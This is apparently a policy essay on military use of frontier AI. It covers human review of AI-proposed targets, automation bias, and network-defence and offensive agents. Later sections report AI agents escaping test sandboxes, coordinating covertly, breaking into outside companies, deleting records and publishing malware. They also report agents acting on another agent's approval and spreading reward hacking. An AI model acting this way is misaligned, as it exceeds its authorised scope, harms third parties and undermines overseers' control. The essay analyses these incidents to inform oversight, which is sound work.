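The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are some supervised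 systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the display, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data sources. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt for more input. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what share of bad targets a reviewer must be able to catch.

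The directive also has a gap concerning frontier models. It allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find potential targets, identify them and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. An operator who spends a few seconds per target choosing from a machine's list seems to satisfy that wording. The directive also doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software such as Maven, which proposes targets for other weapons to hit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the targeting software as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead.

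The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days (until early September) to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report that relays The Washington Post. The report also says that American and Russian diplomats at that month's United Nations weapons talks cut several safety clauses from a draft text, including one that would have had humans review targets identified by AI before a strike.

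Senators have proposed writing parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, their bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons but does not specify what human judgment would look like. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department what staff it has assigned to limit civilian harm from AI decision-support systems as well as from weapons. America's allies have the same difficulty with wording. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, identifies three different formulas for human control among Australia's coalition partners and others.

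### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of human review failing under time pressure predates frontier models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. A person had to approve the launch against the Tornado and could have prevented the one against the F/A-18.

On 23 March 2003 the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no answer, and fired.

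The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The computer's rules for recognising such missiles covered types from all over the world rather than the specific threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler type of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have a full picture of the air traffic. The army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

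A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 under different circumstances. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had ordered Patriot launchers kept on standby. On 2 April a crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), nobody ordered the battery to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved could have stopped it, but did not know that they needed to.

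A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to cause a tragedy. The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks. It operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. The task force wanted operators to be more involved, with better displays and training to support them.

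The shootdowns support claim 2, but they also show that lack of time was only part of the problem. A minute might have been enough to identify the Tornado if the crew that shot it down had had a working link to someone who knew where the friendly aircraft were. Three more minutes with the same display would have helped that crew mainly because the Tornado was about to turn.

Time pressure damages human judgment whether or not a machine is giving the advice, so simply trusting people more does not solve the problem. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The proper comparison for a model is therefore a hurried staff working without one.

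### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. GZERO Media describes it as trusting a fast, confident system over a slow, sceptical human. This bias causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it.

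In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. Eighty students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

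Professionals also seem susceptible to over-trusting automation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire warning while the other engine instruments looked normal. The pilots who faced it all shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been present. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

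Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). More than 500 students and online volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to launch a missile at one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. They had no training and nothing else to consult, so the drop would probably be smaller among trained officers with files to check.

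People can also trust a machine too little. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an aircraft-identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This supports training reviewers well, since a short introductory course could leave them with the level of knowledge at which automation bias is strongest.

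Few published experiments have tested serving officers using frontier models. The most relevant experiment with security staff concerns finding rare weapons, a task similar to catching rare errors in AI outputs. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American screeners. The screeners were worse at finding weapons in simulated bags when at most 5 percent of the bags contained one than when half did. In Wolfe's earlier laboratory work, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

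Like the screener whose bags are nearly all harmless, a reviewer of a good model rarely sees an error. As the model improves, errors become rarer (*f* falls) and the reviewer misses a larger share of them (*s* rises). Improvement is still worth having, because on the laboratory figures a reviewer would let through 3.5 bad items per hundred reviewed at the high error rate and 0.3 at the low one. But a commander who tested the reviewer on a set full of errors would overestimate the share of errors the reviewer catches on the job.

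### A hundred nominations in an hour

Suppose a model sends one officer 100 proposed targets in an hour, and five of them are wrong. The officer has 36 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file.

If the officer catches 80 percent of wrong nominations, one gets through on average. If the officer catches only 30 percent, because the files look alike and the last forty were fine, the average rises to 3.5. The model is equally good in both cases and the officer formally approves every target, so the increase comes entirely from *s* rising from 0.2 to 0.7.

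Adding reviewers helps up to a point. With ten officers, each nomination would get six minutes of review, enough to open a recent satellite image or call the analyst who wrote the report. The extra officers would not help much with an error that none of the files they can open would reveal. If two officers read the same outdated record, the second will usually repeat the first's mistake, so treating their checks as independent would make the review look far safer than it is.

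### Language models in the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the first publicly known to use a frontier model for targeting at large scale. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven helped choose both weapons and targets. The Decoder, citing the Guardian and The Washington Post, reports that the system, which includes Claude, also supplied coordinates and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. Its weapon recommendations took into account stockpiles and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. Air Force Times describes the legal assessment as automated drafting of a justification for each strike.

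When one AI system produces the target, the choice of weapon and the legal case for a strike, an officer can review them together. This is convenient, but the parts do not independently confirm one another. If the model has misidentified the building, its legal draft will probably justify the strike as though the identification were correct.

Most press accounts say that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some say the software suggested roughly that many targets, while others say it suggested hundreds. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes over the first 11 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or even days took seconds.

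According to an opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, Maven's processing rate rose from fewer than 100 targets a day before AI to 5,000 once it included language models. That would be one every 17 seconds around the clock, but the figure describes what the software can process, and no source suggests that officers approved targets at that rate. The article also cites Palantir's Shyam Sankar, who said that preparing 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent in about two weeks in 2026. Analyst time per target would have fallen from between 6 and 13 working days to about ten minutes, assuming the one person worked 12 hours every day. The comparison leaves out the time officers and lawyers spend reviewing a target after the analyst is done.

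None of these sources gives the time a reviewer spent on each target, which is the most important number for claim 2. The closest public testimony comes from an Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the officer had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that its analysts examine each target independently. Lavender is not known to be a language model, but the review problem is the same. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, an academic who campaigns against autonomous weapons, said that people who choose from such a list do provide supervision, but that "how much vetting" they do is a separate question.

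### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Other counts are somewhat higher. The New York Times, citing officials, reported that the US military's investigation had found the United States responsible.

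Reports about the investigation point to old data, although many people suspected that AI had chosen the target. Sources who knew of the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had based its coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency material that did not show the school. The site was next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the computer systems did not exchange information.

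It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude handled this target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command had declined to comment on any role for AI while the investigation was open. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had still released no findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Minab is therefore not a proven AI accident, but the outdated data do not rule out a role for AI, since a model could have ranked the site using those data.

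The strike is relevant to human review in either case. An officer who checked the nomination against the main database would have found that the two matched. Only the note or a fresh look at the site could have exposed the mistake, and the officer would have needed a reason to check either one. This is also the best argument for using AI in the process, because software that searches every connected archive in seconds might have found a note that busy people overlooked for years.

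### Whether AI buys time

Some evidence supports the argument that AI gives people more time to think. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gave models simulated social media posts and asked which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were artificial and no analyst did the task for comparison, but AI could plausibly save hours per case.

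The number of targets the commander asks for determines how the staff use those hours. In another illustration, a staff has 100 working hours a day, and each target needs two and a half hours of reading and half an hour of checking, so the staff can handle 33 targets a day. If a model does the reading and the commander still wants 33 targets, the staff can check each one for three hours. At 200 targets a day they are back to half an hour, and at 1,000 they have six minutes. Each target gets more checking time than it did without the model until the number of targets has grown sixfold, and less after that.

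Even at 200 targets, half an hour of checking may be less useful than it was before the model was introduced. An analyst who has read only the model's assessment, instead of all 37,000 words, starts checking without knowing what is odd about the case. They have to work out where to look, and automation bias makes it tempting to skip that step.

The saved time is most likely to go to checking when something other than analysis limits the pace. A force with few missiles gains little from a longer target list, and planners working on fixed sites months before a war have time to check their work again. The saved time is likely to go to a higher tempo when the targets move, the enemy is shooting back, or headquarters counts targets as a measure of success. A mobile missile launcher may drive off in ten minutes, so a defender who spends an extra hour checking may lose the chance to strike it.

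US officials emphasized speed in the Iran campaign. Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy", and Hegseth ranked slowness as the greater risk in his January strategy. The strike counts are consistent with this emphasis, but American planners had surely prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and some of the time saved may have gone to checking. Claim 2 is plausible for this campaign but unproven, because there are no figures for review time.

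The Pentagon could estimate *s* at little expense. Wolfe and colleagues gave airport screeners a burst of practice bags, half of which contained a weapon, and told them after each one whether they had been right. The screeners then did better when weapons became rare again. A headquarters could similarly plant known errors among its practice nominations and count how many its reviewers catch at 36 seconds, six minutes and half an hour. The results would also show how many targets a day the staff can review before the checking stops working.

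## AI agents with access to cyber tools and weapons

When a model only proposes targets, an officer who spends 36 seconds on each one still has a chance to catch a mistake before a missile is fired, whereas an agent may act before anyone has checked its decision. Claim 3 is that tools give failures greater reach, which raises the average harm *h* in the formula *H* = *N* × *f* × *s* × *h*.

### Capability, access and authority

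Capability is what a model can do, access is what it can reach, and authority is what it may do without asking. Capability comes mostly from the developer's training. Administrators grant access when they connect the model to data and tools, and commanders grant authority. A model that could hack a power station can't harm one it has no connection to, but a much weaker model could shut the station down by mistake if it had the operator's password and permission to use it.

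Suppose an AI model assisting an analyst mistakes friendly activity for hostile activity. It reads the logs of a military supply network and reports that a server is sending out data the way a hacked machine would, when the server is only running its monthly backup. The false report may waste an analyst's afternoon or mislead a commander, but the server keeps running.

A network-defence agent draws the same conclusion from the same logs. It has access to the firewall and authority to use it, so it cuts the server off within a second. If the server handles fuel orders, units run short of fuel until someone works out what happened.

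An agent that assigns drones could mistake a column of friendly trucks for an enemy one. An officer who must approve each attack would have a chance to catch the mistake before the drone is sent, but if the agent can send the drone without approval, the people in the trucks would die.

An agent's authority therefore affects *s* as well as *h*. When no one has to approve an action, *s* is 1 for that action, because there is no review to catch a failure. This matters even if the agent is very accurate. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of which are real attacks, and the agent catches all ten while misjudging only one harmless event in 10,000. If it can block events without approval, it will block about 100 harmless ones a day, ten for every real attack. Analysts could weed out most of these false alarms, but a fast attack might be over before they finished.

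### What the armed forces are fielding

The US Army has said more about its agents than most armed forces. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, set up the small Task Force Lexington to build agents for cyber jobs. By August the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Defense Department's network for intruders every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before humans let them work in the Army's part of the live network.

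Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, says that none of its AI agents acts on its own authority yet. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Eubank described all the work in October as "human-in-the-loop", and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. But Ceder also reports that the agent teams checked in with their human team daily. An agent can take thousands of steps between check-ins, so people may be reviewing some actions afterwards rather than approving them beforehand. That would be reasonable for searching, which changes little on the network. The public accounts do not make clear whether any of these agents may disconnect a machine before a person agrees.

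Eubank also told the October conference that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and that the command intends to reduce its guardrails over time. The first statement covers about six months, and he gave no count of errors with it. The tight guardrails are presumably one reason for the clean record, so it is weak evidence of how the agents will behave under looser ones.

As of August, these agents were also not frontier models. Eubank said then that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial ones, partly because of cost. Smaller models probably make more plain errors, but they are less able to find a way around a restriction.

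Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, would give agents more authority. The Army wants them to take in data from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. These actions fall into seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerable software, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. The Army's requirements include an audit trail, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators must also be able to set confidence thresholds, which tie the level of response to the system's confidence. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October for the pilot, which is worth $2.6 million in total.

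The controls suit actions that people can reverse. An undo function can restore a firewall rule, but not the fuel deliveries that failed in the meantime. Confidence thresholds protect well only if the agent's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. An enemy who learned what raises that confidence could send traffic designed to make the agent cut off the Army's own servers. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, also worries that vulnerable agents would give attackers another way in.

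Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that Griffin's agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that he wants an older threat-detection system, Panoptic Junction, to take action as well. He acknowledges that both raise open policy and legal questions.

The Army justifies this by the need for speed. In an exercise earlier in 2026, officials and technology companies worked through an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, according to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Eubank concluded that if AI only helps the human, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", as Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber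 defenses* (2026) quotes him. That conclusion was largely built into the exercise, since its scenario assumed attackers too fast for people. The threat is real, though. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army's own Cyber Institute at West Point date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025. They also think the technology has outrun the means of using it responsibly, a gap they call a "control deficit".

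Army Cyber Command is developing an offensive program called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents in which the command seeks agents that move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which can mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" given how current models are known to fail. The senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons would not apply to a cyber program. How much human approval the attacks would require is unknown.

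Less is public about agents that direct weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo set a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It isn't known whether the command would let a frontier model assign drones, or what authority the model would have.

GenAI.mil has the most agents. They can access IL5 data, but most are preset assistants and probably have little authority, so a failure would usually result in something like a bad paragraph in an analyst's work.

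### The model as an insider

In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued that governments should guard against misaligned models much as they guard against their own staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) starts from the official US definition of an insider threat, which covers anyone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This includes both spies and clerks who accidentally send a secret file to the wrong address. A model fits the definition if it has the access and takes the harmful action, whether or not it has intentions.

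The memo then compares model behaviour seen in experiments with familiar insider offences. A model that reports its employer to outsiders without permission would be leaking, if the material were classified. One that tampers with a task would be committing sabotage, and one that copies its own weights to another machine might be stealing government property. Models have also covertly sought extra permissions and lied about what they did. Lynch and colleagues add a case of an agent steering a human coworker, which a model with little access of its own might do to use that person's access. They also note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests that first drew attention to such behaviour.

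Apollo Research's memo also objects that the rules cover only people. It cites section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction on insider threats, both of which refer to "a person". The security manual for contractors defines an insider as "personnel". An agency could therefore follow these rules fully without ever assessing an AI agent, even one with wider access than anyone on staff. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models under the conditions of the actual job, monitor them continuously, and add controls that would still work if the testing and monitoring failed. They also want the government to define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

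The analogy works well for access. One of the memo's human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer who used his legitimate administrative control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network to deny the city control of parts of it. Keeping outsiders off the network would not have stopped him, because he was authorized to use it. Security officers limit this kind of damage by giving each employee only the access the job needs and requiring a second person for dangerous actions. Both measures can be applied to a model even if nobody understands how it works.

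The memo goes too far in calling models "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders. It acknowledges that misbehaviour in staged tests may not carry over to deployment, and in June 2026 it could draw on only occasional examples from outside the laboratory. Much better evidence came out over the next four months.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated computers on which the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that was running with reduced safeguards. Many copies of the model, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages and began to share discoveries and divide the work. They reached the internet and then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and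 data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises the copies discussed with one another were among those 198.

They also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

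One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not extend to real outside companies. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. This exchange is particularly relevant to military systems, where authority is supposed to come from a commander, because one agent acted on another's approval when neither had the authority to approve the action. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

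Anthropic also searched about 141,000 test transcripts, and later some 481 million, and found four incidents, comprising seven test runs, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. None involved coordination between agents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where fifteen systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

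The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. This time the testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

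Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, from both tests and internal use, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

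The measured rate of this behaviour depends on which runs are counted. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts never gave the model a chance to reach an outside system. The British figure of nine runs in 43, about one in five, comes from a single model on a hacking task with an open connection. It is the closer guide for an agent that an army sends to attack networks, though 43 runs are too few for a precise rate.

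The developers have good reasons to think that ordinary customers face less risk. The serious incidents involved models running without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyber attack. But an offensive military agent would receive that instruction, and the Pentagon has sought models that refuse less. The developers' reasons therefore apply much more to a staff officer using GenAI.mil than to a program like ECHOTRIBBLE.

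Clear orders would probably help, and military orders usually name the target. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. In a staged version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer Claude models.

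### Many copies of one employee

The insider analogy is weaker on motive. Before granting a clearance, investigators look at a person's debts, grievances and foreign contacts. A model has none of these, and it can't lose a career or go to prison. However, an agency can test an exact copy of a model in 10,000 simulated working days before giving it any access, which would be impossible with an employee. It is hard to design simulated days that would reveal misalignment. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents.

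Copies of a model also share the same faults. Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of sabotaging the work in a given year. The agency should expect one saboteur a year. Now suppose it runs 1,000 copies of a single model, with a one-in-1,000 chance each year that some event brings out a fault that makes them all sabotage the work. The expected number of saboteurs is still one a year, but all 1,000 would appear together in a rare bad year. *H* is the same in both cases, although only the second could bring down the whole agency at once.

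Shared faults also weaken the rule that a second person must agree to a dangerous action, because approval from another copy of the same model may add little. A model from a different developer would be a better check, and a person with independent information probably better still. A faulty model is also harder to remove than an employee. An employee can be removed the same day, but when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he allowed them six months.

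Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

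Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, but 94 percent did when they could see in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI reviewer gave limited protection. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected work cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

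In a military network-defence team, one agent might clear a difficult alert by deleting it. If the shared log then marked the alert "resolved", the other agents could start deleting theirs, even though each might have passed an individual test beforehand. The failure rate *f* would then depend on the other agents' behaviour as well as on the model, so testing agents one at a time would underestimate it.

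The study also found ways to reduce cheating. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after a second. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who had not. This difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes. An armed force could therefore restart its agents often and give them a channel for warnings. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

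All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. OpenAI's incident suggests that cheating can start without being planted. In both cases, the agents had no legitimate way to succeed, either because the test was faulty or because no model had ever solved the exercise. Armed forces sometimes give orders that nobody can carry out within the rules, and an agent needs to be able to report this without being marked down.

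### What an air gap prevents

An air gap would largely have prevented an agent from reaching Hugging Face or a public software repository. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been isolated as intended. An air gap would also make it much harder for a model to copy its weights to an outside machine.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate its test computers, but it relied on software barriers inside a company network that was connected to the internet. Physical separation is stronger but rarely complete, because people still have to bring in software updates and new intelligence. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried malicious code onto American classified networks, as William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in 2010.

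An air gap offers much less protection against harm inside the network. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Earlier in the month, their heavy activity had crashed an internal service. An air gap would probably not have prevented either incident, because the damage was on the agents' side of the barrier. On a classified network, that side holds the intelligence files, the war plans and the targeting software. Dividing the network into compartments and confining each agent to the systems its job requires would limit the damage, but it would make an agent somewhat less useful if its value lies in searching everything.

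Some military agents would not be air-gapped. Much of the Defense Department's everyday network is unclassified and connected to the internet, so an agent that hunts intruders there can have a route to outside systems. An offensive agent must reach the enemy's systems to be useful, and from there it may be able to reach third parties' systems.

An air gap does little to contain an agent that assigns drones, because its commands are supposed to leave the network. The harm the agent can do depends mainly on how many armed drones it controls and whether an officer must approve each attack.

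## What outsiders can check

The officer who approves an attack and the administrator who decides what an agent can access both work for the organisation that runs the agent. If that organisation has misjudged the model, its safeguards may reflect the same mistake. Claim 4 is that hardly anyone else could notice the mistake on a classified network. Outside scrutiny means checking by people who neither built the system nor command it.

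Outside scrutiny is useful mainly because different people look for different things. Suppose a developer's testers and an outside team each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their methods are independent, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). An outside team that repeats the developer's tests would hardly reduce the chance of missing the fault below 30 percent.

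Outsiders can still test the public version of a model, and some of their findings will also apply to the classified version. Tests of the public model that Claude Gov came from would have been roughly right about its deception and sabotage, but misleading about how often it refuses. Outsiders also wouldn't know which tools and data the military had connected to the model.

### Who could look

Private evaluators such as Apollo Research usually test models under agreements with developers, often shortly before a public release. To test one on a classified network, they would need security clearances, which Americans can't apply for on their own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor them, and someone in authority has to agree that they need to see the material. In practice, evaluators need an invitation from the side whose system they would examine. No private evaluator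 is publicly known to have tested a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The government has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But when the commerce secretary renamed CAISI in June 2025, he asked it to lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. It may assist the Pentagon with other tests, but it works through voluntary agreements and can't demand access to a military system. Little is public about the size of its staff.

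The Pentagon's test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has more authority. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. Its staff have security clearances, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether its tests were adequate.

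In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated other testing and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office probably does duplicate some testing, since each service has its own testers. But those testers answer to the service that wants the weapon, which is why Congress set up a separate office.

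Even when the office is at full strength, its main legal power is better suited to missiles than to frontier models. The office can report its findings before a missile programme enters full production. But a developer may replace a frontier model several times a year, and the software around it changes even more often.

The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files and question staff, usually after a complaint or at the request of Congress. In January 2022 the office published an evaluation of how officials managed the contract for Project Maven, the programme that grew into the Maven Smart System. The evaluation did not cover how often the software was wrong. The defense secretary can by law block an inquiry involving sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why. President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025,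 along with more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies. No public report from the office appears to cover frontier models on classified networks.

Members of Congress can see classified information because of the office they hold, and their committees can demand briefings. They don't test models themselves, so they depend on what the department tells them and on knowing what to ask. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House and the companies worked on secret safety measures. If those measures stay secret, outsiders won't be able to judge them.

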